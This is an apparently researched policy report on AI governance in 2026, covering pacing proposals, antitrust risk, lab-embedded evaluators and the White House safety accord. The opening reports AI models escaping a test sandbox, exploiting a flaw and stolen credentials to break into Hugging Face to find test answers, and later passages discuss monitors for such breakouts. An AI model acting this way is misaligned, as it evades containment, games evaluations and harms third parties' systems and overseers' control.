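On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, had escaped from a closed test environment. The models found a previously unknown software flaw that let them reach the internet, then used stolen credentials and other weaknesses to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan reported that they were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

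The incident supported one argument in the open-weights letter, which appeared three days later. OpenAI had never released the research model, so keeping a model closed had not made it safe. The incident also frightened people who might otherwise have ignored a petition about automated research. Mowshowitz wrote that before the break-in he had thought it premature to force companies to slow down, but that OpenAI in particular might now need to stop and fix severe problems.

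It is less clear that the break-in led to the employees' letter. The letter does not mention it, and only one of the 70 launch-day comments did so explicitly. Many more were about the speed of AI research or the pressure of competition. On 4 June, nearly seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause. The organisers may also have started collecting names before the disclosure, since they had more than 1,100 a week after it. Although the idea of a coordinated pause was older, the break-in probably increased the number of signatures and certainly increased the attention the letter received.

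The kind of response politicians made gives a rough way to separate the influence of the break-in from that of the letter. A break-in is a reason to demand better containment, testing and reporting, but it does not by itself suggest slowing all the leading companies together. The break-in could therefore easily explain a response limited to security rules. If the response involved pacing, the letter deserves some credit, along with Anthropic and others who had made the case before.

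The first responses were mixed by this test. On 4 August, Congressman Josh Gottheimer backed the letter and mentioned its 1,300 signers in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026). But he began with the hacking by OpenAI and Anthropic models (Anthropic had disclosed break-ins of its own) and concluded from it that AI needed mandatory rules. Another congressman, Ted Lieu, linked the letter to his proposal for an AI kill switch.

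A month later, the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) also opened with recent reports of AI agents hacking companies. In it, the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI asked developers for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which is much closer to the July letter than to anything the break-in alone would suggest. However, the legislators made this request to the companies, which had themselves asked the government to act.

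### The request by December 2026

The US government was intervening in AI before either letter. In the two months before the employees' letter, officials had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. By early August the administration was close to announcing a voluntary process for reviewing new models. These measures concerned the release of particular American models, whereas the signers wanted an international way to control the pace of development.

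The nearest thing to international action came in late September, when the United States and China agreed during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington to set up a channel for handling incidents involving AI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The channel could help if, for example, an American model broke into a Chinese company and Beijing took it for a deliberate attack. It could also build some of the trust that a later agreement on pacing would need. But it does not measure how fast either country is advancing or give either a way to slow down, so it addresses the problem exposed by the break-in more than the request in the letter.

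President Trump sounded reluctant to go further. "Why would I want to do anything?" he asked reporters on 29 September, arguing that the United States was ahead. He had promised the same day never to "stifle the growth" of the technology, and the voluntary accord that AI companies signed with him that afternoon mainly covered internal controls and audits. The July signers had tried to make their request acceptable to his administration by tying it to existing work and avoiding the word "pause", but this did not overcome his basic objection to slowing down while the United States was ahead.

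The letter had more visible success in spreading its language. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that Amodei used "pace" in the title of a September essay urging companies to slow down, and that other major developers supported the call. Later that month, Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was "pacing our progress", which sometimes meant not training a model. But he was describing one company's decisions, and the signers had asked for a way to pace the whole frontier because they thought no single company could do it alone.

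Some of the technical groundwork did not depend on the government. Mowshowitz pointed readers to research by Soares's institute, which found that anyone with enough information about a model's run can exactly reproduce its activations, the numbers it computes along the way. An inspector could in principle use this to check whether a developer had reported its work truthfully. The letter cannot have prompted this research, which was already public the day after the letter appeared. The research also came from a non-profit, whereas Schulman had hoped that the developers would design such tools themselves.

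Inspectors would also have to decide what to measure. Computing power is one of the easier things for outsiders to monitor, but a limit on it would loosen over time if training became more efficient. Suppose governments cap every training run at a fixed number of operations, and each year new methods halve the number needed to reach a given level of ability. After three years, a developer that obeys the cap can train a model that would originally have needed eight times as many operations. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, or inspectors would have to measure what models can do. Distillation already causes a similar problem. In Anthropic's reply to the open-weights letter, Amodei wrote that distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch and lets China build better models than its supply of chips would ordinarily allow.

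## The September 2026 call to slow down, and competition law

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI all publicly agreed with him the same day. They signed no joint statement, so each could decide for himself what he had agreed to. The exchange produced one specific promise, which Anthropic and OpenAI have since acted on by letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. A joint limit on the pace of development is much harder, partly because it might break American competition law. Within a week, four customers had sued the companies over their leaders' statements.

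### What the four leaders agreed to

The essay followed a week of public warnings. On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the idea of "racing forward at all costs" absurd. Two days later an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced that he was leaving. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives who believed they could not safely slow down alone and wanted governments or rivals to impose restraint on everyone.

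Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing course. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face break-in had also convinced him that a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk.

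He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law makes this difficult.
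3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Altman called the first step a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements. Musk and Hassabis said they agreed too, but Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) mentions no specific promise by either.

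Amodei didn't need anyone else to sign his essay, so it could be much more specific than "Pacing the Frontier" had been in July. But his rivals could praise the essay without agreeing to any particular sentence in it. Only Altman's promise on evaluators is definite enough to check.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's plan would give the evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, and OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

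| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six staff of METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | Each organisation publishes independently |
| Company's control | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request a delay |

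Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI has let in more organisations, but the agreed scope may prevent each of them from seeing some of its work. OpenAI's right to ask for a delay in publication could matter a lot. If an evaluator finds a serious flaw ten days before a model's release and agrees to wait 30 days before publishing, customers will have used the model for 20 days before they can read about the flaw.

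Still, within about two months, both companies had done roughly what their leaders had promised. It is less clear that OpenAI was simply copying Anthropic. In his November essay, Amodei described how good practice spreads without an agreement. When new recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he wrote, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

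Altman responded to the essay too quickly for job candidates to have been the reason. He may also have known about the plan in advance. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed on 15 September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). By November OpenAI had another reason to act, because the White House accord of 29 September called for similar steps across the industry.

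The different terms suggest that the two companies did not work from a common template. Anthropic's public promise probably made it awkward for OpenAI to refuse, and private talks may have made it easier to accept. Google and xAI would be a better test of copying, because Hassabis and Musk praised the same plan without making Altman's promise.

It also helps that a company can safely go first with evaluators. It bears some cost and embarrassment, but it doesn't fall behind as it would if it slowed its research alone. Amodei considered bringing in evaluators the key to verifying any later promise to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, firms keep pacing only if they can discover cheating soon enough. Evaluators could reveal cheating sooner, as long as the companies don't redact the training information their rivals would need.

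### When cooperation becomes an illegal agreement

Amodei's second step is legally riskier. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains how a court might apply it to AI developers.

The court would first ask whether there was an agreement. A company that slows down on its own does not break section 1, even if its rivals then decide to do the same. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts suggesting an agreement, because parallel behaviour alone is not enough. But competitors can make an agreement without signing anything. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors a letter that named all of them and proposed restrictions on cheap screenings. The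 distributors went along with much of it. The Court held that competitors who knowingly accept such an invitation can be guilty of conspiracy, even if they never discussed it with one another.

If there was an agreement, its content determines how strictly a court will judge it. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. A few kinds, including price-fixing and limits on output, are illegal per se. Courts condemn these without considering the reasons for them, because customers usually pay more or get less when competitors restrict supply. A pact to stop developing and releasing models for six months looks like a limit on output.

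Courts do make exceptions. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), which Felstead quotes on the danger of output limits, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason because college teams cannot organise a sport without agreeing on some things, though it still ruled against the NCAA. AI developers would find it harder to argue that they need to agree on how fast to improve their models, since they already sell them without such an agreement.

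Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, and an industry could not exempt itself by arguing the opposite. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic where the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who never bought the product, but a company's lawyers could not count on it.

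Common safety standards are easier to defend under competition law than a pause. Suppose developers A and B agree to release new models only after the models pass a particular test of whether they help people make pathogens. A's model passes in March and goes on sale, while B's doesn't pass until June. The developers still compete, and each gains by making a safe model sooner. If they agree instead that neither will release anything before June, A must hold back a model that has already passed. The first agreement resembles an ordinary product standard, whereas the second mainly limits supply. However, if the developers chose a test that no model could pass, the standard could have the same effect as a pause.

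Similarly, the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, wants regulators to ask whether a collaboration is likely to harm consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than many people assume.

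*Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes four versions of a pause. In each, a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Felstead's analysis suggests that the legal risk depends on who makes the other developers stop.

| Version | What makes other developers pause | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Their own decision, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
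| Joint agreement | A promise to one another | High, because a court may treat it as illegal per se |
| Shared auditor | A contract with the auditor that tests all their models | Lower, but one company's failure still restricts another's output |
| Legal duty | A statute | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is a small step towards the shared auditor. The announced arrangements cover access and reporting, but they do not oblige OpenAI to stop work if METR finds a problem at Anthropic.

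Felstead points out that a pause is more likely to work if developers commit themselves firmly, notify one another, allow inspections and punish cheating, but that a plaintiff could use each of these to prove that an agreement existed. A joint statement with a deadline and an outside checker is more likely to change what companies do, but if it limits output, it is also more likely to get them sued. Companies therefore have a respectable reason, as well as self-interested ones, to keep statements about pacing vague.

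### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in a federal court in California. They hope to represent subscribers across the country and are asking for triple damages, an order against the alleged agreement and a jury trial. They argue that they will get less for their money if the companies improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to.

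The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* rely on press reports and executives' public statements, not leaked emails or secret witnesses, and say the companies made their deal publicly. Stan explains that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance, which resembles the reasoning in *Interstate Circuit*. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they also cite the July letter, whose signers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

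The plaintiffs object to companies agreeing among themselves to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not dispute that the safety concerns are real, and they have no objection to a company slowing down by itself or asking Congress for an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety.

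Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work is probably the subscribers' most useful evidence, because it suggests contact beyond the public posts, but it doesn't establish what the companies discussed. Four executives who favour slowing down have not necessarily agreed on how much or when. To win damages, the subscribers would also have to show that they lost something, such as improvements to Claude or ChatGPT that would otherwise have arrived sooner. News outlets had reported no ruling by early December.

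### Does safety work need a waiver?

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem. In his September essay he wrote that the government could help by mediating talks between developers, or at least by enabling them. To enable the talks, it would not have to take part, but it would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later Altman said OpenAI saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation.

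Amodei and Altman were probably talking about different parts of the plan. OpenAI could admit evaluators, publish test results and follow a safety standard without anyone's permission. A binding limit on the rate of progress is the part most likely to need legal protection. But the subscribers use both statements against the companies, arguing that Amodei's request shows the companies knew their conduct was legally risky and that Altman's reply shows they went ahead anyway. If courts accept that argument, a cautious company will have a reason not to ask in public whether a safety agreement is legal.

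Felstead (2025) warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust law could discourage even clearly beneficial cooperation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind still talked for several weeks, though that fear may have limited what they were willing to discuss.

Washington's response was mostly hostile. On social media, President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", Fortune reported. Congress had passed no exemption when the subscribers sued. AI companies later asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, and the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That request sounds much wider than the narrow waiver Amodei had described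 in September.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted that companies were sincere in asking for more safety rules while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The two requests are compatible, since a company might want both binding rules and permission to cooperate until they take effect. But Ferguson's agency helps enforce competition law, so his suspicion makes an early waiver unlikely. Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the exemption request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

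On 17 November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts to suppose that competing AI firms had agreed that safety required "slowing or coordinating the rollout of new capabilities" (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). It asked whether existing law could handle such an agreement or whether the agreement needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Chamber chose the panel, so the answers are informed opinions and don't measure what antitrust lawyers in general believe.

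Guidance may well come first. The Justice Department and the FTC opened an inquiry in February 2026 into how competitors may collaborate, and they are updating guidelines last issued in 2000 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt*, 2026). Felstead suggested in Lawfare that the agencies promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. That would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue, so a similar promise in August would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit.

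### A brokers' regulator for AI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also exploring a self-regulatory body, through which an industry sets and enforces rules for its members. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers and gets most of its money from the fees and fines they pay.

FINRA gets its power from federal law, which requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to it, so a firm cannot escape the rules by resigning. FINRA can inspect, fine, suspend or expel its members, and expulsion usually ends a firm's business with the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

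Government supervision can also protect an industry's joint rules from competition law. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court refused to apply antitrust law to the fixed commissions that stock exchanges had set for their members, because Congress had given the Securities and Exchange Commission power over those rates. Without that supervision, the arrangement would have been ordinary price-fixing.

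Hassabis proposed a FINRA-style body for AI on 14 July, two months before Amodei's essay. The industry would pay for it, the government would oversee it, and it would begin with voluntary reviews of the most powerful models. Musk called the plan "a good starting point" and Altman called it "thoughtful", according to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. Altman's own idea was an international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Amodei preferred a federal agency that could block a release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.

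A voluntary version would lack most of what makes FINRA effective. A developer that disliked a review could ignore it or leave, and free riders, such as companies that never joined, would face no penalty. If the members decided together when each could release a model, they would also risk antitrust liability under the Sherman Act. Both problems point to the need for a statute, or at least close government supervision. In July, the administration publicly opposed anything like "an FDA for AI", but officials privately admitted that they could not leave the industry entirely alone, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

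The body is still a proposal, and the three companies are not known to have settled its rules, membership or launch date.

Some critics object to self-regulation itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition could produce a race to the bottom, but asked why the industry should be trusted to police itself. He noted that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares to the public, so it would have a great deal of money at stake in any rule it helped write.

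### Amodei's November proposals

In November Amodei concentrated on legislation, which would avoid much of the antitrust problem. Amodei outlined five elements of a law for frontier developers:

- compulsory risk assessments;
- outside testing and auditing;
- evaluators inside the companies;
- speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, perhaps including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help to build the next one;
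- government power to block risky training, as part of pacing the frontier.

He said Anthropic had begun to follow parts of this framework voluntarily. Anthropic can do that without an agreement, but it would bear the cost of any slowdown alone until a law also bound its rivals.

Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". Amodei had answered similar accusations in September, when he wrote that Anthropic had always tried to put caution ahead of profit and had supported regulation even when critics accused it of capture. In November he added that the company had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. These are Anthropic's own claims about its motives, and a company can sincerely want a rule that also protects its position. Amodei presented coordinated pacing as a way to gain time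 "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Whether the speed limit would protect the leading companies depends more on its details than on their motives. Suppose the leading company finishes a much stronger model on 1 January and a smaller rival reaches the same level on 1 April. With a 90-day wait, the leader can start using its model for AI research on 1 April. If the rival must also wait 90 days, it cannot start until the end of June, and the leader keeps its three-month advantage. If the wait applies only to the first company to reach a new level, both can start on 1 April and the lead disappears. That version would be harder to describe as regulatory capture, but it would also give the leader less reason to support the law and its rivals more reason to race to the same level.

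## The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, 17 days after Dario Amodei's essay on slowing down, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models, to have staff and outsiders check the monitoring, and to report the results to a committee of their directors. They set no dates or penalties and gave nobody the power to stop a release. In December, they and a government task force agreed on the first deadlines. There is little sign the accord stopped Congress from passing a law that it would otherwise have passed, but it gave politicians who opposed such a law something to recommend instead.

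### Four layers of checks

The signers for the companies were Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers that each company should set up:

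1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls are working and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
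4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these groups and makes sure the company acts on them.

If a model under test gets onto the internet and starts probing another company's server, a monitor in the first layer should raise the alarm. If it doesn't, the internal team should find out why and have the monitor repaired. The auditor later tests the repaired monitor, and the directors read reports from both the team and the auditor. The company does not have to stop training the model or postpone its release at any stage. This scenario is realistic, since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models under test reached outside systems.

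The fourth layer addresses a real weakness. According to Basu's (2026) *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives would find it harder to withhold information from directors who hear from the safety staff directly. But OpenAI's board had set up a safety committee in 2024 with the power to delay releases, so having a committee is no guarantee.

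The signers did not say what would happen to a company that ignored the accord. Trump called it "morally binding". When reporters asked why they should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He mentioned the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could catch people who use AI for harm (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), but none of them is responsible for pursuing a company that never appoints an auditor.

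### Zuckerberg's draft

Zuckerberg, who had complained in July that rival companies' talk was full of doom, was the accord's main author. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation at the previous week's state dinner for President Xi Jinping, where Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House. Zuckerberg then discussed possible principles with Huang and sent a draft to other executives before they met Trump for lunch on 29 September, according to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Huang helped win over the guests. Two people familiar with the meeting told Politico that he and administration officials had also helped shape the text, though it is unclear which passages they changed.

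Zuckerberg told reporters that he had wanted an accord "that the whole industry could come to". Such an accord can contain only wording that the most reluctant company will sign, and these companies had taken very different positions. Amodei had asked for evaluators with employee-like access and for limits on the rate of progress. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed an industry-funded body under government supervision, while Meta had refused to sign the EU's code of practice.

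The accord contains a weaker version of some of these ideas. The signers agreed that each company should have an outside auditor, but did not promise the auditor any particular level of access. They agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but did not create an organisation to enforce them. They did not agree to limit the pace of development. Leaving this out probably made the accord easier for Trump to sign, and it avoided the kind of agreement most likely to break competition law.

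Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed even this text, and it is unclear why. The accord was meant for companies that train and deploy frontier models, but this does not explain their absence. Both companies train models, have published safety frameworks and belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and Nvidia signed despite being mainly a chipmaker. The proposal was only about a week old, so they may have had too little time to consider it, but that would not explain why they were still missing in December, when the White House met the same six signers.

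### What was new for the companies

Rugaber and colleagues pointed out that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had promised them before. The first layer added the least, because all six signers had published safety frameworks and California already required large developers to follow theirs. Five of the six had also signed the 2023 White House commitments, which included testing by staff and outside experts.

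The third layer required more of some companies than of others. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to let in outside evaluators, so they gave up little by agreeing to an auditor. For xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, the accord turned an idea circulating in the industry into a commitment signed by their leaders.

xAI, whose safety framework reviewers had found weak, may have had the most to change. An internal team and a board committee would at least make it someone's job to notice when a model passed one of the framework's thresholds. But an auditor who checks only whether a company's controls are working could approve a control that works exactly as designed and is far too weak.

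All six companies had signed the Seoul commitments, which included a promise to halt if risks stayed too high, but the accord contains no equivalent promise. It does not cancel the earlier one, but several signers had already weakened that promise, and they did not use the accord to restore it.

### The bill that Cruz blocked

Earlier on the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass a bill with mandatory rules for frontier developers. According to Roll Call, the bill would have set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department.

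| | Accord | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Companies set them together | The board sets enforceable technical standards and security controls |
| Outside check | An external auditor or evaluator | The board gets access to a new model at least 45 days before release |
| Incidents | Not among the four layers | Report within 30 days, or 72 hours if there is an imminent threat to national security |
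| Force | "Morally binding" | Law |

In June, Trump had already signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily give officials up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). For a model due out on 1 December, Warner's bill would have required access by 17 October, while under the June order the company could have offered access on 1 November or not at all. None of the accord's four layers involves giving the government access.

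Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill quickly if no senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. He said the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state AI laws, and he described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. He argued that Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner", and said he was working on a different bill about catastrophic risks with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

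One objection was enough to block the bill, so the result is weak evidence of how many senators supported it. Warner said he had not spoken to any member of either party who thought the Senate could do nothing. At least one Republican, Josh Hawley, was publicly calling for compulsory tests before release. But Cruz's objections showed that it was harder to agree on who should act than to agree that something must be done.

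### Did the accord take the place of a law?

The accord does not appear to have caused Cruz's objection. He objected before the White House had published the text, and the reasons Roll Call reported did not include the accord. The bill did not have a number yet, and it would still have needed approval from the House and probably from a president who opposed new AI rules.

There is more evidence of an effect in the House. Johnson was sitting beside Zuckerberg when the idea came up. After the lunch he resisted calls for regulation and praised the industry's "statement of principles", but would not commit to any legislation. He also said that new technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier report by a House task force on AI, and called consensus "elusive", according to Duball. The accord gave him an answer to people who wanted the government to act, though he might well have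 opposed legislation without it.

The signers wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law, but that they were committing to the steps regardless. Like the 2023 commitments, the statement sets no date for codifying them and no test for deciding when to do so.

Legislators could still use the accord as a model, as California's did with the companies' safety frameworks. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, hoped the talks would show which "self-imposed regs" companies could work under and might lead to a form of certification. Amodei's November proposals for a law included outside auditing, which all the signers had by then endorsed. The signers would find it awkward to argue that outside auditing was impossible, although they could still oppose making it compulsory.

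### A start, or enough?

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" and that how to deal with the risks was "still under discussion". Zuckerberg also called it a start, so the phrase alone doesn't show whether someone supports regulation. Amodei's meaning is clearer from his later proposals, which asked for a government power to block risky training.

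Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord tried to balance regulation with freedom to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia, a computer scientist, was wary of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies approaching the biggest share offerings in history would regulate themselves at the expense of their shareholders. In a leaked prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its technology might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

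Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, objected on more basic grounds that Americans would be safer only with legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" that lead developers to make unsafe decisions. The accord does little to change those dynamics. A company can hire an auditor without falling behind its rivals, so six competitors could agree to do so in about a week. A company most needs to know what its rivals will do when it is deciding whether to postpone a dangerous but profitable model, and the accord left that decision to each company.

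Auditors, like the evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, could help rivals trust one another. But under the accord, the auditors' reports go to a company's own directors, so its rivals and the public will learn what the reports contain only if somebody publishes them.

### The task force and its deadlines

When Trump signed the accord, he promised to name someone to oversee it. Five days later, Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported that Trump had chosen Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force whose members included Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. One of its vice-chairs is Andrew Ferguson, the competition regulator who had doubted the companies' sincerity when they asked for an antitrust exemption.

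The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the task force had commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers and was planning a system for companies to give early warning of breaches and hacks. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, were to run a working group on the accord. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". They did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, and the accord gives them no power to punish a company.

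On 3 December the task force met representatives of the six signers, who agreed to the accord's first deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments from the White House statement.

| What each company should have done | By |
|---|---|
| Set up a staff team that watches over the safety of its models | End of 2026 |
| Appointed an outside auditor | End of 2026 |
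| Announced a roadmap, with dates, for its technical controls | End of 2026 |
| Adopted minimum standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Had independent directors meet to check compliance (an aim only) | End of January 2027 |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor as writing that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord. The deadlines do remove one of the accord's main weaknesses, because outsiders can check in January whether each company has named an auditor and published a roadmap. Most companies probably will have, judging by the rush of safety frameworks just before the Seoul deadline.

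But the companies can meet all five deadlines before anyone has learned whether their models are safe. The companies set no date for finishing an audit. The roadmap must include a timeline, but each company decides its length. The controls are supposed to monitor models in "critical areas" to keep the models from entering systems unexpectedly, but *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) noted that nobody had defined those areas. The board review is the softest commitment, because the companies only "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January, according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

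The order of the deadlines also limits what the first board review can achieve. A company could hire its auditor on 31 December, then adopt its minimum standards and hold the committee meeting on 31 January. The directors could confirm that the company had filled the right posts, but they would have little evidence of whether the controls worked, because the standards would be a few hours old and the auditor would have been there for only a month.

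Faisal also reported that the task force and the companies would now communicate through the Frontier Model Forum. In June, two of the accord's six signers, Nvidia and xAI's parent SpaceX, were not members of the Forum, while Microsoft and Amazon, which have not signed the accord, were. Unless the membership has changed, Nvidia and SpaceX will deal with the government through a group they don't belong to.

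### What makes an auditor independent

The signers promised an "independent external auditor" without saying who qualifies. In *Schellman CEO*, a November article for Fortune, Avani Desai (2026) criticized the accord for not defining independence or explaining how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through audits of very different quality.

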